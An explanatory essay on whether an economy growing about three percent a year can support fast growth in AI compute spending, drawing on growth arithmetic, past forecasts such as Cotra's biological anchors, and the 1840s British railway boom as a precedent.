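# Whether an economy growing three percent a year can support a rapid build-out of AI compute

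## How a fast-growing sector fits inside an economy growing three percent a year

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it sits in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. Spending on chips and data centres has lately grown by roughly 70 to 100 percent a year, while the economies that supply the money, workers, chips and electricity grow by about 3 percent. A sector can grow faster than its economy for a while, but not forever, because it would eventually become larger than the whole economy. How long compute can keep doing so matters to anyone hoping for, or worried about, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

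This definition is based on an AI system's effects rather than its abilities. A system could outperform specialists in many fields and still not qualify if factories, hospitals and offices carried on much as before. The change used for comparison is also very large. The world economy began to accelerate only after 1820, according to GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), a notice from the Dutch research centre behind the main database of historical incomes. HumanProgress, a website on living standards, estimates that average real income rose more than tenfold between 1800 and 2008.

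### The record of growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Statisticians count only the value each producer adds, so the steel in a car is not counted twice (Our World in Data, *Global GDP over the long run*, 2025). Nominal GDP uses each year's own prices, and real GDP removes inflation. In the third quarter of 2026, US nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent and real GDP at 4.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Rising prices account for the difference. *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth* gives nominal growth of 4.95 percent a year from 1790 to 2012, of which 1.27 points were inflation and 3.68 were real growth.

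The 4.3 percent growth came in a strong quarter. Growth was 2.2 percent the quarter before, and the long-run American average is also below 4.3 percent. The yearly figures in *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, imply average growth of 3.2 percent a year between 1929 and 2024, or 3.1 percent counting from 1947. Since 2000, growth has averaged 2.1 percent a year. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Gross domestic product, 10-year compound annual growth rate* shows the slowdown starting around the turn of the century, with growth averaging 3.2 percent a year from 1989 to 1999, 1.9 percent over the next decade and 2.3 percent over the one after that. Three percent is therefore close to the long-run average but somewhat higher than recent growth.

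Growth in single years has sometimes been far from the average. *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026), DBnomics' reproduction of the official series, shows annual growth since 1930 ranging from minus 12.9 percent in 1932, during the Great Depression, to plus 18.9 percent in 1942, during the wartime mobilisation.

World income per person grew 1.72 percent a year from 1900 to 2016, according to HumanProgress. Population grew about 1.3 percent a year over the same period, from about 1.6 billion to about 7.5 billion, so total output grew about 3 percent a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates growth of 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026, with the advanced economies at 2.1 percent, as reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The forecast already accounts for the AI boom. The IMF's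 economists think the boom is offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil, and they assume it will moderate.

China has the record for sustained fast growth in a large country. The World Economic Forum's *8 things you need to know about China's economy* (2016) puts its average growth at close to 10 percent a year from 1978 to 2014. The World Bank says over 9 percent since 1978, and the state newspaper China Daily gives 9.5 percent for the forty years to 2017, against 2.9 percent for the world. An economy growing 10 percent a year doubles in a little over seven years. But China was catching up, using methods and machines that richer countries had already developed, and no rich economy is known to have sustained anything close to 10 percent for decades. China's own growth has since slowed, with 4.5 percent forecast for 2026.

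### How large a share, and how soon

Three percent is an average across sectors, some of which shrink while others boom, so it doesn't cap the growth of any one of them. A sector that makes up a thousandth of GDP can double every year for several years and barely show in the national figures. GDP growth does limit the share of the economy that the sector can reach and how fast workers, materials and money can move into it.

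The time a sector needs to reach a given share follows from compound growth. Let its spending start at a share *s* of GDP and grow at a rate *g*, while GDP grows at a rate *n*. After *T* years spending has multiplied by (1+*g*)^*T* and GDP by (1+*n*)^*T*, so the share has become *s* × ((1+*g*)/(1+*n*))^*T*. Setting this equal to a target share *S* and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(S/s) / ln((1+g)/(1+n))

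The sector's growth rate and the economy's have to be both nominal, or both real and adjusted with the same price index, so that inflation cancels out. A common mistake is to compare nominal spending growth with real GDP growth, which overstates how much faster the sector is growing than the economy.

A starting point is the capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large computing networks, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the five companies' capex at 0.6 percent of US GDP in 2022 and a forecast 2.4 percent in 2026. The ratio is rough because it compares worldwide spending, some of it on warehouses and offices, with US output alone.

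Suppose this spending starts at 2.4 percent of GDP and grows 70 percent a year, while nominal GDP grows 5 percent. The formula gives ln(10/2.4) / ln(1.70/1.05), or 1.427 divided by 0.482, so spending would reach 10 percent of GDP in just under three years. It would equal the whole of GDP in less than eight years, which is impossible, so growth at this pace has to end within a decade or so.

The time spending takes to reach 10 percent of GDP depends heavily on the sector's growth and hardly at all on the economy's. If spending doubles every year, it takes 2.2 years instead of three, and if spending grows 30 percent a year, it takes 6.7. If nominal GDP grows 10 percent a year instead of 5, it takes about four months longer. A larger economy does not add much time either. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so 2.4 percent of American GDP is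 about 0.6 percent of the world's. Growing from 0.6 to 10 percent of world output takes a little under six years.

The speed at which resources must move is easier to see by looking at growth in the rest of the economy. Total growth is the average of the sector's growth and the rest of the economy's, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. With total nominal growth fixed at 5 percent, the faster the sector grows, the slower the rest of the economy must grow.

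| Year | AI spending at start of year, % of GDP | Nominal growth left for everything else, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 10.2 | −2.4 |

In the first year hardly anyone outside the sector would notice. By the third, if prices are rising 2 percent a year, the rest of the economy is shrinking in real terms, and in the fourth it shrinks even in current dollars. The current-dollar decline begins when the sector's share of the economy passes *n*/*g*, here 5/70 or about 7 percent. Above that share, the sector grows by more dollars each year than the whole economy does, and the difference has to come out of something that people were previously buying or building.

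This calculation is deliberately strict because it treats every dollar of AI spending as a dollar of domestic production, when a country can also import. If a company in Texas installs chips from Taiwan, the spending counts as US investment, but the chips are subtracted as imports in calculating GDP, so fewer American workers and factories have to change what they do. The world as a whole cannot import, and ABC News reports that the United States and China already account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. AI might also loosen the constraint by raising *n*, but the table assumes it does not.

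The formula also does not determine what *S* should be. Some early forecasts capped spending on one training run, the process of producing a single AI model from data, at 1 percent of GDP. For all AI investment together, a more physical yardstick is total private fixed investment, meaning what businesses and households spend on buildings, equipment, software and homes. It is about 17 percent of US GDP in Wachter and Wachter's figures for 2026. A build-out at 10 percent of GDP would take well over half of that, unless the country consumed less and invested more.

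### More compute from each dollar

Compute has grown faster than the spending on it because chips have improved. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks data on AI, estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips have become more expensive, but their performance has risen faster than their price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

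If spending grows at an annual rate *g* and price-performance at an annual rate *p*, purchases of compute grow by a factor of (1+*g*)(1+*p*) each year. With *g* at 70 percent and *p* at 49 percent, the factor is about 2.5. This is close to Epoch AI's finding that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The factor was about six in 2023, and there are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. If growth in real spending on chips slowed to 3 percent a year, in line with the economy, new compute would still grow by about 53 percent a year and double about every 19 months. Most of that growth would come from better chips.

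The multiplication is only approximate, partly because price-performance applies to chips, and a data centre also needs a building, cooling and a power supply. Epoch AI notes that quality improvements make real investment in computers grow faster than the nominal figures, while rising construction costs make real investment in data centre buildings grow more slowly. If buildings and power take a growing share of each dollar, compute per dollar of capex improves by less than 49 percent. Price-performance also depends on what sellers charge. Nvidia already earns a high margin, and a shortage that let chip makers raise prices further would slow price-performance growth even if engineering progress continued at the same pace.

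Chip counts also understate the gain. Analysts often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed, but peak speed is a poor guide to how much useful work a data centre does. Epoch AI found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold.

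### Stock and flow

Spending and purchases are annual flows, but AI developers can use the whole stock of chips bought so far and still running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents as of January 2026. Wachter and Wachter link the flow to the stock with the standard equation, in which next year's stock is this year's, less the fraction that wears out or becomes obsolete, plus new investment.

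When chip purchases have been growing very fast, most of the stock is new. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the last two years account for 84 percent of everything ever bought. Epoch AI similarly notes that two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if chips lasted forever. Because there are so few old chips to retire, the stock keeps growing for years after purchases stop growing.

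Suppose that every chip runs for five years, that purchases of compute have grown 2.5-fold a year until now, and that companies buy the same amount of compute each year from now on. The stock of compute begins at 1.65 times a year's purchases and reaches 2.6 times after one year, 3.6 after two and 5 after four. It then stays level because retirements equal purchases, but it has tripled without any growth in purchases. If spending stays flat instead, and price-performance keeps improving by 49 percent a year, the stock grows almost eightfold over the same four years and keeps growing after that. If purchases of compute had continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock would have grown 39-fold over the four years.

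If spending levelled off, the build-out would slow a great deal but continue. Suppliers would be hit harder, because a chip factory or building firm that has expanded to serve rising orders depends on how much its customers spend each year. It would stop growing even while their stock of compute kept climbing.

### What can run short first

The calculations so far leave out any delay between spending money and having working compute. In practice, capital, labour, or the supply chains for chips and power may limit the build-out well before AI reaches 10 percent of GDP.

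Capital comes from the builders' profits, from lenders and from shareholders. The hyperscalers began with large profits from other businesses, but capex that grows 70 percent a year overtakes profits that grow more slowly. Outsiders then have to cover the gap, and they will want to see revenue. Wachter and Wachter write that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in step with their spending.

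Physical supply also limits the build-out. Advanced chips come from a few factories that take years to build, and data centres' demand for electricity is measured in gigawatts (a large power station supplies about one). If the lead time for a factory or a power line, meaning the wait between deciding to build it and being able to use it, is several years, then next year's supply depends mostly on decisions already made, and extra spending goes partly into higher prices. Economists call the extra cost of expanding quickly instead of slowly an adjustment cost. In the simplest version of Wachter and Wachter's model, companies that discover a more productive technology jump straight to the amount of capital they want. Wachter and Wachter have to add adjustment costs to get a build-up that takes several years, as real ones do.

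The labour constraint is a shortage of particular skills more than of workers overall. Even a very large building programme employs a small part of a national workforce, but it needs electricians, pipefitters and chip-plant technicians, who take years to train and mostly have jobs already. Higher pay can draw them from other building sites fairly quickly, but those sites then lose workers. The total number of these workers can grow only if their training began some years earlier.

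## Early forecasts that tied AI spending to GDP

Between 2020 and 2024, several forecasters estimated how far spending on AI could grow before the size of the economy limited it. Most forecast the cost of a single training run, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, the last of them, forecast all AI investment, which is far larger.

Most of the other forecasts borrowed from or argued with Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report from 2020. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and "TAI" stands for transformative AI. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Cotra said the forecast was based on the computation needed to train one model that would be transformative once it was copied and put to work everywhere. The forecast estimates both how much compute that training run would need and how much compute a developer could afford in a given year.

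### The compute that transformative AI would need

Cotra measured compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how many operations a transformative model would take, so Cotra started from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, and made six estimates of the computation needed to match it. Epoch AI gives the median and the weight of each estimate.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight, % |
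|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5 |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^32 | 15 |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but with hours or days of experience | 3 × 10^34 | 30 |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but with weeks to decades of experience | 10^37 | 20 |
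| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network. The "horizon" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra named it as the largest source of uncertainty. The remaining 10 percent of the weight covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

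The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude. Even the lowest, the lifetime anchor, is about 4,000 times the roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022. All the estimates assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

### What a developer could afford

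The compute affordable for one training run in any year is the money available for the run multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. Cotra's model assumes that in 2025 the largest run costs $1 billion, in 2020 dollars, and a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The price of compute then halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy, then grows with that economy at 3 percent a year.

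Hadshar collects the reasoning behind these numbers in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 required spending to double about every six months, which Cotra thought consistent with the recent pace and with the budgets of companies like Google. After that, Cotra expected companies to need more than promising research results to justify the expense. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and could perhaps borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion each against their market value. A company might therefore spend hundreds of billions on one project by 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would make the whole project cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years requires spending to double every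 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two.

The formula for the growth of a sector's share gives the date when the cost of a run reaches the cap of 1 percent of GDP. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3 percent growth it reaches $24.3 trillion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and 1 percent of that is $243 billion, or 243 times the starting cost of $1 billion. A cost that doubles every two years grows 41.4 percent a year, so it reaches the cap after ln(243) / ln(1.414/1.03) = 5.49 / 0.317 = 17.3 years. That is in 2042, when a run would cost about $400 billion.

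When spending reaches the cap, its growth immediately drops from 41 percent a year to 3 percent. The cost of the largest run rises by about $120 billion in the last year before the cap and by about $12 billion in the first year after it. With falling prices included, growth in affordable compute drops from 87 percent a year to 36 percent.

The effect on the forecast is smaller than this drop suggests. If algorithms become twice as efficient every three years from 2025, without the ceilings Cotra put on technical progress, a developer in 2042 can afford the equivalent of about 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the median of the genome anchor. The medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable around 2048 instead of 2046, and the long-horizon anchor around 2059 instead of 2053. Raising the cap to 10 percent of GDP would delay the date it binds by only seven years.

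Cotra's model gave a probability of about 8 percent that the compute needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as a median date for transformative AI, and in 2022 moved it to 2040.

### Why 1 percent

The cap came from the cost of two American megaprojects. By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost a total of 1.7 percent of one year's GDP over five years, or about 0.3 percent a year. The Apollo moon programme cost 3.6 percent over its four peak years, or about 0.9 percent a year.

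The one percent cap looks only modestly higher than Apollo's spending because it covers just the compute for the final run. By Cotra's ratio, a whole project with a run at the cap would cost 2 to 10 percent of a year's GDP. The low end is close to the Manhattan Project's total cost as a share of GDP, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo's.

Cotra considered using a share of world output but chose national GDP, which offered more past projects for comparison. A share of world output would also have had to be a smaller percentage, because coordination across the whole world would probably be weaker than within something the size of a nation. Cotra was unsure about the choice and suggested that it would be better to estimate the value a transformative model would create and how much of that value its developer could keep, then work out how much a rational company would invest. Cotra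 guessed that companies would spend less than this because they would have trouble raising the capital.

### Extrapolating the trend

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead extrapolated the trend without a cap. They started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown more than elevenfold a year.

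At Google's cloud prices, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost about $1.65 million, and training a model on the trend line for compute at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million. If the trend continued, one training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Cheaper compute would delay the GDP date only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Even the faster improvement is only 41 percent a year, while training compute grows by more than 1,000 percent a year.

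Lohn and Musser didn't expect anyone to spend such sums. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a note from 2021, compared the trend with later large experiments and found that it had ended at about the time OpenAI published it.

Their prediction that AI research would have to turn partly away from ever more compute, towards better algorithms and specialised applications, has held up less well. Algorithms did improve a great deal, but compute also kept growing very fast, even at less than half the old rate. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

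Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, made a similar projection in 2023, but with a date about ten years later. Heim warned that the hardware cost of one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s (Fortune, 2024). Heim also saw this as a sign that growth would hit a limit, because a model would have to be very capable to justify spending even 1 percent of GDP on it.

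In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier used better data to estimate when the largest training run would reach Cotra's threshold of 1 percent of US GDP. Cottier estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 and found that it had roughly tripled each year. If costs kept growing at that rate from $3.27 million, the cost of the most expensive system in the data, the largest run would reach $233 billion, or 1 percent of 2021 US GDP, in 2032. But costs for the largest systems had grown by only about 58 percent a year since 2015. Using that slower rate and a starting cost of $380 million in 2025, Cottier's best guess was that spending would reach the threshold in 2040, with a 90 percent range from 2033 to 2062. Cottier warned that the adjustments rested partly on intuition.

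### The superforecasters

The lowest forecasts came from "superforecasters", people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions. In 2022, 80 of them and 89 experts on various existential risks took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where they predicted how much compute for the largest AI experiment would cost. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median was $35 million by the end of 2024, and their forecasts for later years implied that the cost would double every 8.4 years. At that rate it would reach about $300 million in 2050.

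Many forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. They argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, that developers were running out of text to train on, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth of models. Some suspected that companies had been spending for status. A minority based their estimates on company budgets and past megaprojects, as Cotra had, and gave higher figures.

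With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI instead of 2050. The slow growth in spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million, so the $35 million forecast was wrong almost immediately. The superforecasters did worse than Cotra even though they answered two years after her report and about a nearer date.

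### What the largest run costs now

Developers rarely disclose the cost of a training run. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the record cost among the models in Epoch AI's database. By July 2026 it had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4, which suggests something like $500 million. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so the true record is probably higher.

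The cost of a data centre gives a rough estimate of the cost of a training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt facility at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The largest sites are now approaching that size. If the facility lasts five years and one training run uses all of it for three months, the run's share of the cost is about $2.1 billion.

Counting operations gives a similar estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate a training run's cost by dividing its total FLOP by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. A run of 10^27 FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, at 30 percent of peak speed and $2 an hour per chip, would cost about $1.9 billion, and newer chips would lower that cost. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the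 first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold yearly growth from there would reach 10^27 in mid-2026.

Either calculation could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so their agreement is partly luck. Still, $2 billion is a reasonable central estimate for late 2026. A company like Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, could easily afford that. Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, gives a higher figure, $3 billion to $5 billion, according to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Cisco sells networking equipment for data centres, and his figure may include work done before the final run.

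| Forecast | Implied cost of the largest run in 2026 | Year in which a run reaches 1% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1.4 billion | 2042 |
| Trend rejected by Lohn and Musser, 2022 | More than US GDP | 2024 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | $0.04 billion | After 2100 |
| Cottier's simple trend, 2023 | $0.3 billion | 2032 |
| Cottier's best guess, 2023 | $0.6 billion | 2040 |

Cotra's forecast is the closest. Its $1.4 billion, in 2020 dollars, is roughly $1.8 billion in today's money. The first billion-dollar run probably came somewhat later than 2025, but costs have since risen faster than Cotra assumed, by 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI, against 1.4-fold in the model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. It also quotes a bolder 2024 forecast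 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of runs of up to $10 billion within two years, though there is no good evidence yet of a $10 billion run.

The cap remains untested, because $2 billion is only about 0.006 percent of US GDP. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a run would reach 1 percent of GDP in early 2031, or in early 2033 if they grew 2.4-fold a year.

Cotra's largest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), used a report card by John Crox to compare the forecast with Epoch AI's data. Growth in spending and in compute per dollar was close to what Cotra had assumed, but algorithmic efficiency improved by about 200 percent a year, when Cotra had expected about 30 percent. Cotra had based the algorithmic estimate mainly on one paper about a fairly easy image-recognition task, and had acknowledged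 that it was the least researched part of the model.

This error changes how much the GDP cap matters. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, a run of 10^27 FLOP today is worth about 7 × 10^29 with 2020 algorithms. That is well past the lifetime anchor's median, so that anchor was probably too low. If spending on the largest run now grew by only 3 percent a year, while compute prices kept halving every 2.5 years and efficiency kept tripling every year, developers would still reach the medium-horizon anchor around 2034. This estimate is optimistic, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, and a developer whose budget had stopped growing could run fewer of them.

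### One run and all AI investment

Those experiments already cost more than the final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Final runs made up 12 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Developers spend more on experiments because they want to know that a training recipe works before they commit to a long and costly run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

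At these ratios, a developer whose final training runs cost 1 percent of US GDP would spend 4 to 10 percent of GDP on research compute, not counting the compute needed to serve customers. Total investment would therefore hit a limit well before any single run reached Cotra's cap of 1 percent. The hyperscalers' capex is forecast to be 2.4 percent of US GDP in 2026, which is more than twice that cap but doesn't breach it, because the cap applied to a single run.

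Comparisons with megaprojects have since shifted from the cost of a training run to total investment in compute. When Epoch AI considered what a "Manhattan Project for AI" might involve, it compared that total with the peak GDP shares of the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Private companies now spend a larger share of GDP than either project averaged. They also expect customers to pay for much of what they build, which neither project could expect.

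*Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner, forecast that worldwide AI investment would reach about $500 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3 percent of US GDP, by 2027. Spending has so far run ahead of that forecast. Wachter and Wachter put the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about double that for 2026. Some of this spending is not for AI, but the figure also excludes every other company. If the five hyperscalers' spending then grew by about a third in 2027, it would reach $1 trillion.

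Aschenbrenner's later figures, about $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030, are much harder to reach. The 2030 figure is a quarter of today's US GDP. Aschenbrenner could at least point to precedents for the $1 trillion figure, since British railway companies in the 1840s and American telecommunications companies in the 1990s also spent very large sums on new networks within a few years.

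## Railway and telecommunications investment booms

The British railway boom was by far the larger of Aschenbrenner's two precedents. In 1847 private investors spent 7.3 percent of Britain's GDP on building railways, up from 1 percent three years earlier. The same share of American GDP today would be about $2.3 trillion, slightly more than Aschenbrenner forecast for AI in 2028.

Britain's railway boom took place in a slow-growing economy. GDP in current prices rose by an average of 1.8 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, and it fell in a third of those years.

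### Britain in the 1840s

Nobody measured GDP at the time, so the figures rely on later scholars' reconstructions. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, gives the amounts used to calculate the shares below.

| Year | Railway investment, £ million | Share of GDP, % | Share of all investment, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 17 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 28 |
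| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2 | 43 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3 | 50 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7 | 47 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2 | 41 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5 | 28 |

*Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010) uses older estimates, in which railway investment peaked slightly lower, at 6.7 percent of GDP in 1847. In Odlyzko's figures, railway investment grew almost ninefold in three years, or a little over 100 percent a year. That is at least as fast as spending on AI chips and data centres has grown recently.

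Railways took half of all British investment in 1847, but they did not visibly crowd out other investment, which rose from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847. Both could grow because Britain invested far more of its income, with total investment rising from 6 percent of GDP to 15 percent. The economy did show signs of strain in 1847, the last year of the boom. GDP excluding railway investment grew by less than 2 percent while consumer prices rose 17 percent, so the rest of the economy probably shrank in real terms. But the harvest had failed and food was expensive, so the railways were at most part of the cause.

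Railway spending rose well after investors' enthusiasm did. A railway company needed an act of Parliament to make landowners sell, and construction took several years after that. Parliament approved 805 miles of line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Railway share prices doubled between 1843 and August 1845 and then began to fall, but investment more than tripled over the next two years. Odlyzko writes that companies kept building even when shareholders had lost hope, because a finished line would earn a small return and an abandoned one would earn nothing.

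A railway boom in the mid-1830s, about half as large as that of the 1840s, ended in a fall in share prices, and critics declared it a disaster. A few years later many of its lines were open and profitable. Investors in the 1840s therefore had some reason to think the sceptics would be wrong again, and they ignored the warnings.

### Workers and materials

Men with picks and shovels, known as navvies, built the railways of the 1840s. richardjohnbr (2008), in *Railways*, a history blog that gives no references, puts the construction workforce at an average of 172,000 between 1845 and 1849, roughly 3 percent of working men. Railway Archive's *Navvies* puts the peak at more than 250,000, which may well be consistent with that average.

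*The Railway Navvy* (Brooke, 1989), a study of census and court records, finds that contractors rarely had trouble recruiting navvies. The countryside had a large surplus of farm labourers, many without steady work, and in southern Gloucestershire the railways offered wages a fifth to a half higher than farms did. A fit man could do most of the work after a little training, and skilled trades made up only 10 to 20 percent of the workforce on most lines. The shortages that occurred were local. One contractor in Northamptonshire posted agents on the roads to offer jobs to passing men, and everywhere men left for the fields at harvest time.

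The number of civil engineers also grew quickly, quadrupling between 1841 and 1851, according to richardjohnbr. Materials do not appear to have been a binding limit. By the same source's figures, railways used about 18 percent of the country's pig iron between 1844 and 1851 and 25 to 30 percent of its bricks in the 1840s. Those are large shares for a new source of demand, but the iron industry was already expanding.

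New railway lines cost much more than their promoters had promised. Investors expected to pay about £20,000 a mile, but Odlyzko (2012) found in *The Railway Mania* that the real cost was usually 50 to 100 percent higher. If a shortage of labour or iron had been the main reason, costs should have fallen after the boom, but they didn't. Odlyzko blames expensive land, high construction standards and bad forecasts.

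### Paying in instalments

Railway companies sold partly paid shares. An investor paid a small deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it, a request known as a call. Campbell found that by the end of 1845 investors in the new companies had promised £158 million and paid £15.6 million. The stock exchange listed 186 new companies, but the cash they had received would have fully financed only about 18 of them.

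The small deposits also magnified gains. If an investor had paid £6 on a £100 share and others came to expect the finished railway to be worth £106 a share, the partly paid share would sell for about £12. A 6 percent rise in the railway's value would thus double the investor's money. Campbell estimates that new railway shares in 1845 returned an average of 107 percent on their first day of trading, and would have returned about 7 percent if fully paid.

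Losses grew in the same way, and the calls arrived as prices were falling. Most investors who couldn't pay out of savings had to sell some shares to keep the others. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that a company's shares did 9.7 percent worse than the market in the week of a call. The gap was 4.7 percent over the five weeks around the call, so some of the loss was temporary, but calls came so often that they kept pushing prices down.

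The calls made the boom possible as well as painful. They let companies commit to years of construction before raising the money, and they generally obliged shareholders to keep paying even after changing their minds. Shareholders could sometimes stop paying and give up their shares, and Campbell found that they did so more often when the next instalment was larger than the share would be worth.

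### Why the spending fell

Money became scarcer in two stages. The Bank of England raised its discount rate in October 1845, and railway shares began a long decline, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The blog's series *Crisis Chronicles* describes how harvests then failed in England and Ireland, merchants paid for imported food in gold, and the drain on the Bank of England's reserves led to the commercial crisis of 1847. In October 1848 several leading railways announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction.

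Tight credit alone would probably have caused a delay, as it had in the 1830s. The more serious problem was that the network had grown too large for its traffic. Odlyzko's 2012 figures imply that the railways' revenue grew by 43 percent between 1845 and 1849, or about 9 percent a year, which was excellent for a business in a stagnant economy. But the length of track in service grew by 136 percent, so each mile earned about 40 percent less. By the end of 1849, an index of railway shares had fallen 64 percent from its peak.

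Historians disagree about whether railway investors should have foreseen the poor returns. Odlyzko argues that published traffic figures were enough to show that the new lines could not earn what their promoters promised. Campbell calculates that even at the peak, the price of a new railway was reasonable if it would eventually pay a dividend of about 5.2 percent on its capital, when established railways were paying up to 7.2 percent. The new lines' dividends peaked at 4.6 percent in 1849 and fell to 1.9 percent by the end of 1850. Campbell's calculation shows that prices were reasonable if the established railways' profits continued, but those profits came from a small network on the best routes, and tripling its length was bound to change them.

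The boom left Britain with about 6,600 miles of railway in 1850, up from about 2,100 in 1844. The construction workforce had fallen below 36,000 by 1852, but railway revenue doubled during the 1850s. It is less clear whether the country got good value. Contemporaries and later observers saw the network as inefficient, although Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse one. The historians whom the economist Tim Harford (2025) consulted for *Are bubbles good, actually?* were also less positive about the outcome than the popular view, which is that investors lost money but the public benefited.

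### American railways after 1865

The American railway boom was spread over a much larger country and a much longer period. According to *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the Columbia finance professor Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), investment averaged 2.4 percent of GDP from 1865 to 1890, a period that included a severe interruption.

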